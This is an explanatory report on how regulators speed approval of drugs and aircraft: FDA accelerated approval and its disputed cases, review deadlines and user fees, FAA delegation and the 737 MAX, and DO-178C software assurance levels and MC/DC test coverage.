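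Some of the 19 drugs may still help patients. Their trials may have been too small to detect a gain in survival, or patients in the control group may have later switched to the new drug, which would have hidden the gain. But the companies were supposed to prove the benefit, and after five years they had not. The count could also be too favourable, since OncLive's *In 5-Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer* notes that the researchers relied on published results, which may overstate the benefit.

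### Estimates of life-years gained

Defenders of the pathway object that a count of drugs treats one that saves thousands of lives the same as one that few patients take. *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* cites a model that instead estimates the total benefit to patients, using survival results from trials and data on how many people took each drug. By this estimate, earlier access gave about 911,000 American patients a total of 263,000 more life-years, an average of three and a half months each. The total ranged from 148,000 to 368,000 life-years under different assumptions. The model covered 69 treatments approved between 2006 and 2022, according to *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology*, published by Johnson & Johnson, which sells cancer drugs.

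In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) made a separate estimate for Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. They used insurance claims to estimate how many patients had received a drug for each of 90 cancer indications from 2012 to 2020 before the indication's conversion or withdrawal. They then fitted survival curves to trial results and compared patients on the new drug with those on standard treatment.

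About 179,000 patients gained a total of 76,164 life-years, an average of five months each. Of the 90 indications, three (one for melanoma and two for lung cancer) accounted for 68% of the total, 41 brought no gain, and four shortened lives. Conversion to regular approval did not always mean that a drug had been shown to extend life, as 80% of the patients took drugs that the FDA later converted, but only 45% took drugs with a demonstrated survival benefit. Medicare spent an additional $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per life-year gained.

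In both models, early access therefore lengthened lives overall. They count only months of survival, so they leave out side effects that make those months worse and pain relief from drugs that don't extend life.

### Five disputed approvals

An ineffective drug stays on the market until a trial produces a negative result and someone acts on it. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) describes a study of four withdrawn cancer indications. The first negative result came 12 to 113 months after approval, and withdrawal came 1 to 47 months after that result.

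**Avastin.** In February 2008 the FDA approved Avastin, alongside chemotherapy, for metastatic breast cancer. In the supporting trial, it had raised median progression-free survival from 5.8 to 11.3 months but had not clearly improved overall survival. In two later trials, it delayed progression by only about one to three months, and patients did not live longer. Its side effects included severe bleeding and heart failure. The FDA proposed withdrawing the breast cancer approval in December 2010, but the manufacturer, Genentech, demanded a hearing, and the agency did not revoke the approval until November 2011. Avastin remained on sale for other cancers.

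**Makena**, a hormone injection, was meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. In a trial of 463 women, 37% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, against 55% on placebo, and the FDA approved it in 2011. Results from the confirmatory trial, with about 1,700 women, came out in 2019. In that trial, 11.0% of women on the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, against 11.5% on placebo, and the babies were no healthier. The company argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk. FDA staff proposed withdrawing the approval in 2020, but by the end of 2021 the agency had still not scheduled the hearing on the proposal. It withdrew the approval in April 2023, four years after the negative result.

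In February 2021 the FDA approved Pepaxto for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, because about 24% of 97 patients had responded to it. The confirmatory trial was already under way, so the result came within months. Patients on Pepaxto lived for a median of 19.7 months, compared with 25.0 months on an existing drug. The manufacturer, Oncopeptides, stopped selling it in the United States that October but later asked to keep the approval, arguing that the drug harmed only patients who had previously had a stem cell transplant. European regulators approved the drug in 2022 with limits on its use in such patients, but the FDA rejected the argument and withdrew its approval in February 2024.

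**Aduhelm**, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. With more data, one trial showed slower mental decline at the high dose and the other did not. The FDA's outside advisers recommended against approval, but the agency approved the drug in June 2021 because it judged that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help. It gave Biogen about nine years to confirm the benefit. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that three advisers resigned, and that congressional investigators raised the possibility that the FDA had used the accelerated approval pathway to get around inadequate clinical results. After Medicare restricted payment, few patients took the drug, and in 2024 Biogen abandoned both it and the confirmatory trial. Amyloid removal still proved to have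 some value as a surrogate for clinical benefit. Lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, slowed decline by 27% in an 18-month trial, though doctors disagree about whether patients notice the difference.

**Elevidys**, a $3.2 million gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, gives muscle cells the instructions for a shortened version of the protein that patients lack. In 2023 the FDA approved it for boys aged four and five who could walk, using the amount of this protein in their muscles as the surrogate. The confirmatory trial then failed to show an improvement in movement scores, its main target. In June 2024 the FDA nevertheless granted ordinary approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not. In 2025 two teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure after treatment, and that November the FDA limited the drug to patients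 who can walk. The treatment can't be undone, so withdrawing approval protects only patients who have not yet received it.

### A break-even calculation

A simple model shows when early approval does more good than harm. Suppose that a drug has probability p of working. If it works, accelerated approval brings it to patients t years early. If it doesn't, it stays on the market for τ years. The same number of patients, N, take it each year in both cases. Each patient-year on a drug that works brings a benefit b, and each patient-year on a useless one does harm h, through side effects, cost or the loss of a better treatment. Then

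expected benefit = p × N × t × b

expected harm = (1 − p) × N × τ × h

The benefit exceeds the harm when

p > hτ / (bt + hτ)

If b and h are equal, they cancel, leaving p > τ / (t + τ). Three years is a realistic value for t because it is close to the median time to conversion, and Merck estimates that its cancer drug Keytruda reached patients about three years early. The table gives the probability of success needed to justify early approval under these assumptions.

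| Time a useless drug stays on the market | Benefit and harm equal | Benefit five times the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 years (cancer drugs, 2014–2024) | 52% | 18% |
| 3.8 years (confirmatory trial under way at approval) | 56% | 20% |
| 7.3 years (confirmatory trial not under way) | 71% | 33% |
| 9.5 years (cancer drugs, 1992–2013) | 76% | 39% |

The first and last times are medians from Jenei and colleagues, and the middle two come from Tibau and colleagues. If benefit and harm were equal, a drug with a 60% chance of working would pass at the recent speed of withdrawal but fail at the old one. The last column better fits a fatal disease with no other treatments. Patients with such a disease have little to lose, so even slow withdrawal may be tolerable.

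Among the 39 indications for which Liu and colleagues had results, 51% improved survival or quality of life, about the same as the lowest threshold in the middle column. The real balance at equal weights is probably worse, because some drugs without a demonstrated benefit received ordinary approval and nobody plans to withdraw them. The model also gives every effective drug the same head start, but trials tend to confirm the best drugs quickly, which shortens their head start. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that indications with a survival benefit received ordinary approval after a median of 2.15 years, compared with 3.70 years for the others.

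Naci and colleagues found that breast cancer indications with a survival benefit spent an average of 16.3 months under accelerated approval, while those without one spent 36.4 months. If a month on an effective drug gained as much life as a month on an ineffective one lost, 69% of indications (36.4 / (16.3 + 36.4)) would need a survival benefit for the gains to offset the losses. Only three of the six had one. In their model, the 31,245 patients still gained 1,648 life-years overall, or about 19 days each, because the benefit per patient-year was larger than any loss of life on the ineffective drugs. The cost was $4.5 million per life-year gained.

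The FDA can also improve the balance by choosing drugs that are more likely to work. Tibau and colleagues graded the early results on a European scale of clinical benefit, and indications with low grades had 4.6 times the odds of being withdrawn. Drugs that targeted a particular genetic feature of the tumour had about a quarter of the odds of withdrawal that other drugs had.

### The 2022 reform

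Congress changed the law in December 2022, after the dispute over Aduhelm. The FDA must now set the conditions of the confirmatory trial by the day of approval, and these can include enrolment targets and a completion date. It may also require the trial to be under way before approval. Companies must report progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA must publish what they report.

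Congress also replaced the hearing that had delayed the Avastin and Makena decisions. Before withdrawing an approval, the FDA must now give notice and explain its reasons, offer the company a meeting and a written appeal, and invite and answer public comments. It must also consult an advisory committee if the company asks and no committee has yet considered the matter. The statute sets no deadline for these steps. Pepaxto was the first drug to go through them, and the FDA took about seven months from its formal proposal to its decision. Makena's case had begun earlier and stayed under the old procedure.

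Requiring companies to start the confirmatory trial early may save more time. In FDA data on cancer drugs, cited in Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*, conversion to full approval took an average of three years if the trial was running at accelerated approval and 4.9 years if it began later. Once a doctor can prescribe the drug, patients are reluctant to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. But the early start may not have caused the whole difference, since companies may start sooner when they have more money or more confidence in a drug.

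### FDA policy since the reform

The FDA has explained in draft guidance how it means to use these powers. *Accelerated approval* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports that the agency will not consider a drug for the pathway if an adequate confirmatory trial is infeasible, and that labels must describe the uncertainty about the drug's benefit. FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) counts a trial as under way only if it has a realistic completion date, it has begun to enrol patients, and the company's progress and plans make timely completion likely. Where approval would make recruitment especially hard, the FDA may require enrolment to be complete first. It allows exceptions for some rare diseases and for outbreaks that have not yet happened.

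The same draft describes a way to avoid starting a second trial. A company can run one randomized trial, seek accelerated approval based on early surrogate results, and keep following the same patients until it can measure the clinical outcome. The control group is in place from the start. However, the company has to pay for the large trial before it can sell the drug, which is harder for a small firm.

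These rules apply only to companies that use accelerated approval. According to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, a study in *JAMA* found that most approvals of cancer drugs for adults over the past two decades were ordinary approvals for expanded uses, based on surrogate endpoints. Ordinary approvals don't carry the same requirement to confirm a benefit or allow the same expedited withdrawal, so stricter rules for accelerated approval may leave much of the reliance on surrogate endpoints unchanged.

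The FDA's June 2026 draft on evidence of effectiveness applies more widely. In it, the agency favors clinical endpoints, a preference that Arnold & Porter suggest could signal a change in its attitude to accelerated approval. For drugs that meet the legal criteria, though, the draft still allows surrogate endpoints that are reasonably likely to predict a benefit.

The draft would also make ordinary approval easier to get. Companies have traditionally needed two well-controlled trials, and the FDA now proposes to accept one persuasive trial in more cases, backed by other evidence such as results from similar drugs. This would partly formalise existing practice. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that the most common number of studies per new drug had been one since 2017. If ordinary approval becomes faster, accelerated approval will save less time,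 so it will need a higher success rate to be worthwhile. If the head start were 18 months instead of three years, the threshold in the first row of the table would rise from 52% to 68% at equal weights.

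## Speeding the review with fees, deadlines and delegation

Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug on less evidence. An authority can instead require the same evidence but review it faster by hiring more reviewers, starting to read before the application is complete, or letting the manufacturer's own staff make some of the findings. A faster review can still let more harmful products through, even if the formal standard stays the same, because hurried reviewers may miss problems and employees may be too lenient with their employer.

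### User fees and review deadlines

In 1987 the FDA took a median of 29 months to approve a new drug, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review written for emergency physicians. Patients' groups and drug companies complained about the wait, and Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and in return the agency commits to deciding most applications within a set time. The FDA and the industry negotiate these goals every five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). The agency may collect the fees only if Congress keeps up its own funding for the work.

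The FDA aims to review a standard application within ten months and a priority one within six. Priority review is mainly for drugs that may significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. For entirely new drugs, these periods start after a two-month check that the application is complete. If the evidence falls short, the FDA can meet the deadline by sending the company a letter listing the deficiencies instead of approving the drug.

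*Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) found that the median time from first application to approval fell from 26.6 months before the 1992 law to 9.9 months after mid-2012. The additional reviewers probably account for much of this, but the mix of drugs also changed, with the share that had a special designation or expedited pathway rising from 49% to 74%. The review for emergency physicians reports that the FDA eventually approved 60% of the drugs it reviewed in the early 1990s and 80% by 2000. Companies may have submitted better applications, or reviewers may have become more lenient, and the approval rate alone doesn't show which.

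The fees have also made the FDA dependent on money from the companies it regulates. Fees covered 7% of the cost of the prescription drug programme in 1993 and 75% in 2023. The charge for an application with clinical data has risen from $100,000 in 1993 to $4.6 million now, RAPS reports. A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the fee doesn't directly reward approval. But critics cited by the Congressional Research Service worry that relying on this income could make the agency's scientists less impartial.

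### Are drugs approved at the deadline less safe?

An agency is in trouble as soon as it misses a deadline, but a mistaken approval may take years to be discovered. Reviewers who are still unsure as the deadline approaches therefore have a reason to finish the review anyway. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, looked for signs of this by comparing the later histories of drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with those of drugs it approved at other times.

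| Later event | Odds ratio, approval just before the deadline against other times (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 (1.3–27.8) |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 (1.2–20.5) |
| Manufacturer stops selling at least one dosage form | 3.3 (1.5–7.5) |

The intervals are wide because few drugs are withdrawn, so reclassifying a few could change the result. The FDA argued that this had happened. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency could not reproduce the numbers and was sending the journal a detailed letter. An FDA official also said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the drugs approved at other times are a small and possibly unusual group.

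Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the analysis over a longer period and again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before a deadline. They suspected that the last steps of a review, when officials settle the label and the risk management plan, suffer most. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounders. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant link between approval just before a deadline and later safety problems. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed the FDA's 2008 letter.

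Both sides agree that decisions pile up before deadlines. It is harder to show that this harms patients, because the FDA can approve an obviously good drug early, while a doubtful one takes all the time available. Drugs approved just before a deadline would then cause more problems even if nobody had rushed. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) partly avoids this difficulty by looking at dates unrelated to a drug's merits. In several countries, approvals surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and drugs approved at those times are associated with more hospitalizations and deaths. This makes it more plausible that haste does some harm, but it doesn't support the size of the 2008 estimates. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that earlier access to good drugs could outweigh any such harm.

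### Rolling submission and the Covid-19 vaccines

Reviewers can also save time by starting sooner. Since 1997 the FDA has offered "fast track" status to drugs for serious conditions with unmet needs, which lets their makers submit an application in parts. Reviewers can assess the animal studies and the manufacturing data, for example, while the last clinical trial is still running. The total work stays the same, but less of it remains when the trial ends.

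The makers of the Covid-19 vaccines saved time by overlapping almost every stage of development. Pfizer and BioNTech combined the three phases of human trials in one protocol and began the large final stage on 27 July 2020, while they were still following the first volunteers. The US government paid for factories and bought doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If a vaccine had failed, that money would have been lost, but no patient outside a trial would have received the vaccine.

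The trial's final stage had about 44,000 volunteers, but it finished quickly because the virus was spreading fast. By November, 170 volunteers had developed Covid-19, of whom 162 had received the placebo and eight the vaccine. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December, less than five months after that stage began.

Some of the speed came from accepting less evidence. The FDA first authorised the vaccine for emergency use, asking for a median of only two months of follow-up after the last dose, and gave full approval in August 2021. About 22,000 volunteers had received the vaccine, so by the rule of three, a harm that none of them suffered could still affect one person in 7,000. Doctors did not recognise the vaccine's rare risk of heart inflammation, mainly in young men, until 2021, after millions of people had been vaccinated.

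### The national priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA announced a pilot programme, described in its *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, to review selected drugs in one to two months. The company submits as much as possible in advance and stays in close contact with reviewers. The review team then takes its recommendation to a panel of senior officials for discussion, and the relevant FDA centre makes the decision under the usual legal standards. The FDA reserved the right to take longer if an application was incomplete or its scientists saw other reasons to do so.

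*FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs by 12 November 2026. Several reached the market at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have. They include the first cholesterol-lowering PCSK9 inhibitor in pill form and a gene therapy for inherited deafness, which also received accelerated approval. The first approval came only in December 2025, so it is too early to tell whether these drugs will have more safety problems than others.

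Critics objected to both the timetable and the choice of drugs. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the one-to-two-month target almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", RAPS's *DIA* reported. A drug could qualify by being affordable or made in the United States. In a comment published by the consumer group CSPI (2026), the signatories argued that such criteria lie outside the FDA's remit and politicise the selection. If the number of reviewers stays the same, time spent on voucher drugs also leaves less for the rest of the queue, so other patients wait longer for their drugs.

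The FDA has awarded no vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May 2026. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the programme, which the health department denies. McGovern adds that career scientists are again in charge of the timelines for the nine drugs still in the programme.

### Why aviation authorities delegate

Certifying a new airliner requires many thousands of findings that a part of the design meets a rule. The FAA delegates many of these findings to the manufacturer's employees, because it has never had enough engineers to make them all and because manufacturers often know more about new technology than it does. In 2019 the agency's acting head told the Senate that the FAA would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do the work itself.

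The FAA originally appointed individual engineers who worked for the manufacturer but reported to the agency on certification matters. Since 2009, a unit within Boeing has made findings on the FAA's behalf under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, the unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised it had fewer than 50 staff.

Three safeguards are meant to keep such a unit independent. It operates separately from the teams that design and sell the aircraft, managers may not put pressure on its members, and the FAA audits it and makes the most important or novel findings itself. In the European Union, approved design organisations must also have a second engineer check each demonstration of compliance. All these safeguards are weaker if the authority doesn't know which findings matter most, and it relies largely on the manufacturer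 to tell it what is new.

### MCAS and the 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Its larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wing than those of earlier 737s. When the nose was already high, the engines produced extra lift that tended to push it higher, so the pilot needed less force on the control column than the rules allowed. To address this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

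In its first design, MCAS acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, when both the angle and the acceleration were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds. A steep angle alone could now trigger it, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time and act again five seconds after the pilot corrected it. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors on each flight, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

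Boeing had classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The grade decides how much protection a system needs. FAA rules don't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, but they allow one to have "major" effects if it is rare enough. Boeing based the classification on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem within a few seconds and switch off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but did not reproduce the other cockpit warnings that a bad sensor would set off. It also did not fully reassess the danger of repeated activations after making MCAS stronger.

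In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and described the result as catastrophic. Investigators for the House of Representatives later found that Boeing employees with delegated authority knew about the test but did not report it to the FAA.

On 29 October 2018 a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave a reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots how to switch off the stabiliser motor and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing revised the software. That December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, about 15 more fatal crashes could follow over the life of the fleet. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The pilots switched off the motor,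 but at that speed they could not turn the stabiliser by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died in the crash.

### What the FAA knew

The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017 as an amendment to the 737's existing type certificate. FAA engineers had seen the early version of MCAS, and the agency left approval of the relevant safety assessment to Boeing's unit. Some FAA flight-test staff knew that MCAS had been extended to low speeds. But the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency's certification engineers did not examine MCAS in detail until January 2019, after the first crash.

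The FAA officials who set pilot training requirements were also misinformed about MCAS. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if that training was required. At Boeing's request, the FAA left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about how MCAS worked at low speeds.

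A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's assessment was adequate. It also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's unit. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the unit's members who responded had reported such pressure. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including the reliance on one sensor, a badly calibrated replacement part and mistakes by the airline. In September 2020, the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's assumptions and secrecy and the FAA's weak oversight, and described cases where FAA managers overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour.

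A committee appointed by the transportation secretary was more favourable, judging that delegation was sound overall and that treating the MAX as a new type would not have made it safer. This view has some merit, since FAA engineers given the same assessment with the same assumptions about pilots might have accepted it too. But delegation removed the chance that somebody outside the company would ask why such a powerful function depended on one sensor.

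Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the underlying assumptions about how pilots will behave. It must also approve the members of a company's unit, and the law penalises managers who interfere with them. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the Act found that Boeing had made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate against unit members, for instance through their pay.

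### Comparing Boeing's inspectors with the FAA's

Each aircraft that leaves the factory also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Boeing's unit used to issue these certificates as well. The FAA took the task back for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, when it had concerns about production quality.

In September 2025 the FAA began to return this authority to Boeing by having Boeing's unit and FAA inspectors issue certificates in alternate weeks, so that both groups examined similar aircraft from the same production lines. After eight months the FAA compared their results and found them similar, as Walsh (2026) reported in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*. From 20 July 2026 Boeing could again issue the certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA continues its audits, and its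 inspectors now have more time to look for problems earlier in production.

This is better evidence about delegation than most authorities have, because it compares the delegate with the regulator on the same task. But Boeing's staff knew about the comparison, which gave them strong reason to be careful, and they may be less careful in a few years. Similar findings also show only that the two groups were about equally good, and both could still miss serious faults. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The FAA was issuing the certificates for new MAX aircraft itself when that one left the factory, and its inspectors missed the fault because the cabin lining hid it.

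The comparison also did not test the kind of judgement that failed with MCAS. An inspector can check a finished aircraft against an approved design, but an engineer who grades the danger of a new function must imagine what could go wrong, with no earlier answer to check against. The July decision covers only individual aircraft and gives Boeing no new authority over approving aircraft types.

### The call for faster certification

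Type approval remains slow. The 737 MAX 7 received its certificate in August 2026 after more than eight years. *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reported that on 30 September the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, called for faster certification and warned that the United States could fall behind China. Duffy argued that private investors won't pay for new aircraft if approval takes a decade, according to *USA wollen neue Verkehrsflugzeuge schneller zertifizieren* (airliners.de). At the time, the FAA was holding back approval of the larger MAX 10 because of a software problem.

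The FAA had already proposed in June to write common exemptions and special conditions into its rules, so that manufacturers need not apply for them each time. The agency negotiates these when a design doesn't fit the existing rules, and it has granted some of them many times. The change would save administrative work on questions the agency has already settled, without reducing scrutiny of new ones. It would have done little to speed up the MAX 7's certification, though, because much of the delay came from Boeing having to redesign an engine anti-ice system that could overheat.

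## Matching evidence to danger in aircraft software

An authority can also save time by asking for less evidence about the parts of a product that could do little harm. For example, an airliner has software that moves its control surfaces and software that plays films to passengers. Checking the film software as thoroughly as the flight-control software would take a lot of work and make the aircraft almost no safer.

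Committees of industry and government experts have written guidance for aircraft software since 1982. The current edition, DO-178C, dates from 2011, and authorities accept it as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets the regulations. According to EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, DO-178C sets out objectives for each stage of the work, activities that can meet them, and the evidence that shows a manufacturer has met them.

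### From hazard to software level

Before assessing the software, engineers list the aircraft's functions, such as flight control and fuel management, and ask what would happen if each one failed. A function can stop, work wrongly, or do something nobody intended. Rushby (2011) notes in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that the last two are often more serious than stopping. If an autopilot switches itself off, the pilots can fly by hand, but if it pushes the nose down, they have to counteract it.

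Engineers grade each failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it. They may change the design to reduce the danger, for example by adding a backup. They then give each piece of software a level from A to E, based on the worst failure it could contribute to. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists how many objectives apply at each level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
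|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous: safety margins shrink greatly, or the crew may be unable to cope | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major: safety margins shrink significantly | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor: safety margins shrink slightly | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains that "with independence" means someone other than the author must do the checking. Moving from level A to level B removes only two objectives, but 12 fewer need an independent checker. The largest drop, 36 objectives, is between levels C and D. At level D, for instance, engineers no longer have to test the detailed design or measure how much of the code their tests have run. The number of objectives is only a rough guide to the time saved, since some take far more work than others.

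Requiring less evidence for less dangerous software is safe only if engineers rate the danger correctly. If they underrate it, as Boeing did with MCAS on the 737 MAX, they can collect too little evidence at every later step.

### Following a requirement into the code

NASA's *Multi-condition Software Requirements* gives a simple example of a software requirement: if a unit's mode is "standby" and its status is "enabled" or "active", the software must store the current time. Suppose that this unit is on an aircraft, and that maintenance staff use the stored times to diagnose faults. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, describe the chain of documents that leads from such a need to a working program. Here it might run as follows:

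1. The system requirement is that the unit must record when it was ready but idle.
2. The high-level software requirement is NASA's sentence, which defines "ready but idle" in terms of mode and status.
3. The low-level requirements name the exact inputs, the format of the time and the place in memory where the program stores it.
4. A programmer writes source code that meets the low-level requirements.
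5. A compiler translates the source code into object code, the instructions that the aircraft's computer runs.

At each step before the last, reviewers check that the new document is accurate, can be verified and complies with the one above it. Engineers then test the object code. One test sets the mode to "standby" and the status to "enabled", and checks that the right time appears in memory. Other tests feed in abnormal inputs, such as a status that doesn't exist, to see whether the program handles them.

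Engineers also record which requirement each piece of code and each test belongs to, a practice called traceability. Reviewers can use these links to find requirements that nobody implemented and code that no requirement calls for.

Some requirements appear only during design. A designer might decide to keep only the last 100 recorded times, although no system requirement mentions a limit. DO-178C calls such a limit a derived requirement, and the engineers responsible for system safety must consider its effects. They might object that a fault could take more than 100 entries to become apparent.

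Independent checking matters because a programmer who misreads a requirement will probably write a test with the same mistake. The checker can work for the same company as the programmer. The FAA also delegates much of its software oversight, and Rushby notes that the manufacturers' approved engineers review the work at set stages.

### How much testing is enough

Even if every requirement has a test, some of the code may never run during testing. Engineers therefore measure structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that their tests have exercised. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the three measures that apply to aircraft software. The NASA requirement shows how they differ. Let A mean that the mode is "standby", B that the status is "enabled" and C that the status is "active". The program should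 store the time if A and (B or C) is true.

**Statement coverage**, which applies to software levels A to C, requires every instruction to run at least once. A single test with A and B true and C false is enough, because it makes the program store the time. But if the programmer had written "A or (B or C)" by mistake, the program would still store the time and pass the test.

**Decision coverage**, required for levels A and B, means that the tests make each decision true at least once and false at least once. The engineer could add a test in which all three conditions are false. The faulty program correctly does nothing in that case, so it passes again.

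**Modified condition/decision coverage** (MC/DC), which applies only to level A software, also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For a decision with three conditions, four tests are enough.

| Test | A | B | C | Should the program store the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
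| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The outcome changes within each pair, so each condition affects it independently. The faulty program fails test 2 because it stores the time in the wrong mode. A program that left out C would fail test 4.

Exhaustive testing of three conditions would take eight tests, one for each combination. In general, a decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC and 2ⁿ for exhaustive testing. With 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while exhaustive testing needs about 69 billion and would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second.

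The smaller set can miss some errors. Code that requires exactly one of B and C to be true before storing the time would pass all four tests. It would go wrong only when A, B and C are all true, a combination the tests leave out. B and C can't both be true in NASA's example, because the unit has one status at a time, but they could be if they were signals from two separate sensors.

For most decisions in real code, MC/DC needs no more tests than decision coverage. Hayhurst and colleagues give figures for about 20,000 logical expressions in five level A systems from two aircraft models. Of these, 81% had a single condition, for which both criteria need the same two tests, and only two expressions had 36 or more conditions. The extra work therefore falls on a minority of decisions, which are also where a programmer is most likely to make a logic mistake.

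Coverage measures how thorough the tests are. Engineers shouldn't raise it by writing tests to fit the code, because such tests would count whatever the program does as correct and could never reveal that the programmer had failed to implement a requirement. If the tests miss part of the code, engineers must find out why. They may have forgotten to write a test or a requirement, or the code may serve no purpose.

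Rushby argues that MC/DC therefore does more than make testing thorough. Engineers can achieve it only if the requirements are detailed enough to match the branches in the code, and trying to achieve it exposes code that no input can reach. DO-178C allows manufacturers to use other methods that serve the same intent, but it doesn't state the intent of most objectives. A manufacturer could replace MC/DC with a quicker way of testing thoroughly and lose the other two benefits without noticing.

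### Sharing a computer

On older aircraft, the autopilot and the flight management system had separate computers. A faulty autopilot could send bad data to the flight management system but could not stop it from calculating. On modern aircraft, many functions share a computer and a network, so a fault in a level D program could overwrite the memory of a level A program or use up its processing time. Without protection against such faults, engineers would have to develop every program on the computer to level A.

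Partitioning provides that protection. The operating system gives each program its own area of memory and its own share of processor time, and the network limits what each can send. The level D program then can't interfere with its neighbour, so it needs to meet only 26 objectives instead of 71.

The operating system must meet the level of the most critical program it hosts, and it must keep the programs apart even when the hardware develops a fault. It must also be configured correctly, and Rushby reports that the configuration file may run to hundreds of thousands of lines. The work is worthwhile when many less critical programs share the computer.

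Partitioning doesn't prevent a program from acting on wrong information. Rushby cites an incident in which the slats, which give the wing more lift at low speed, retracted during take-off because of false signals that a thrust reverser had unlatched. Engineers who had examined each system separately could easily have missed this interaction. The FAA therefore has to consider how the systems behave together, even when the computer partitions them well.

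### What the evidence costs

Moy and Ledinot report that verification can take up to seven times as much effort as other development work, which is seven-eighths of the combined effort. The sevenfold figure comes from a NASA call for research proposals and is not an average.

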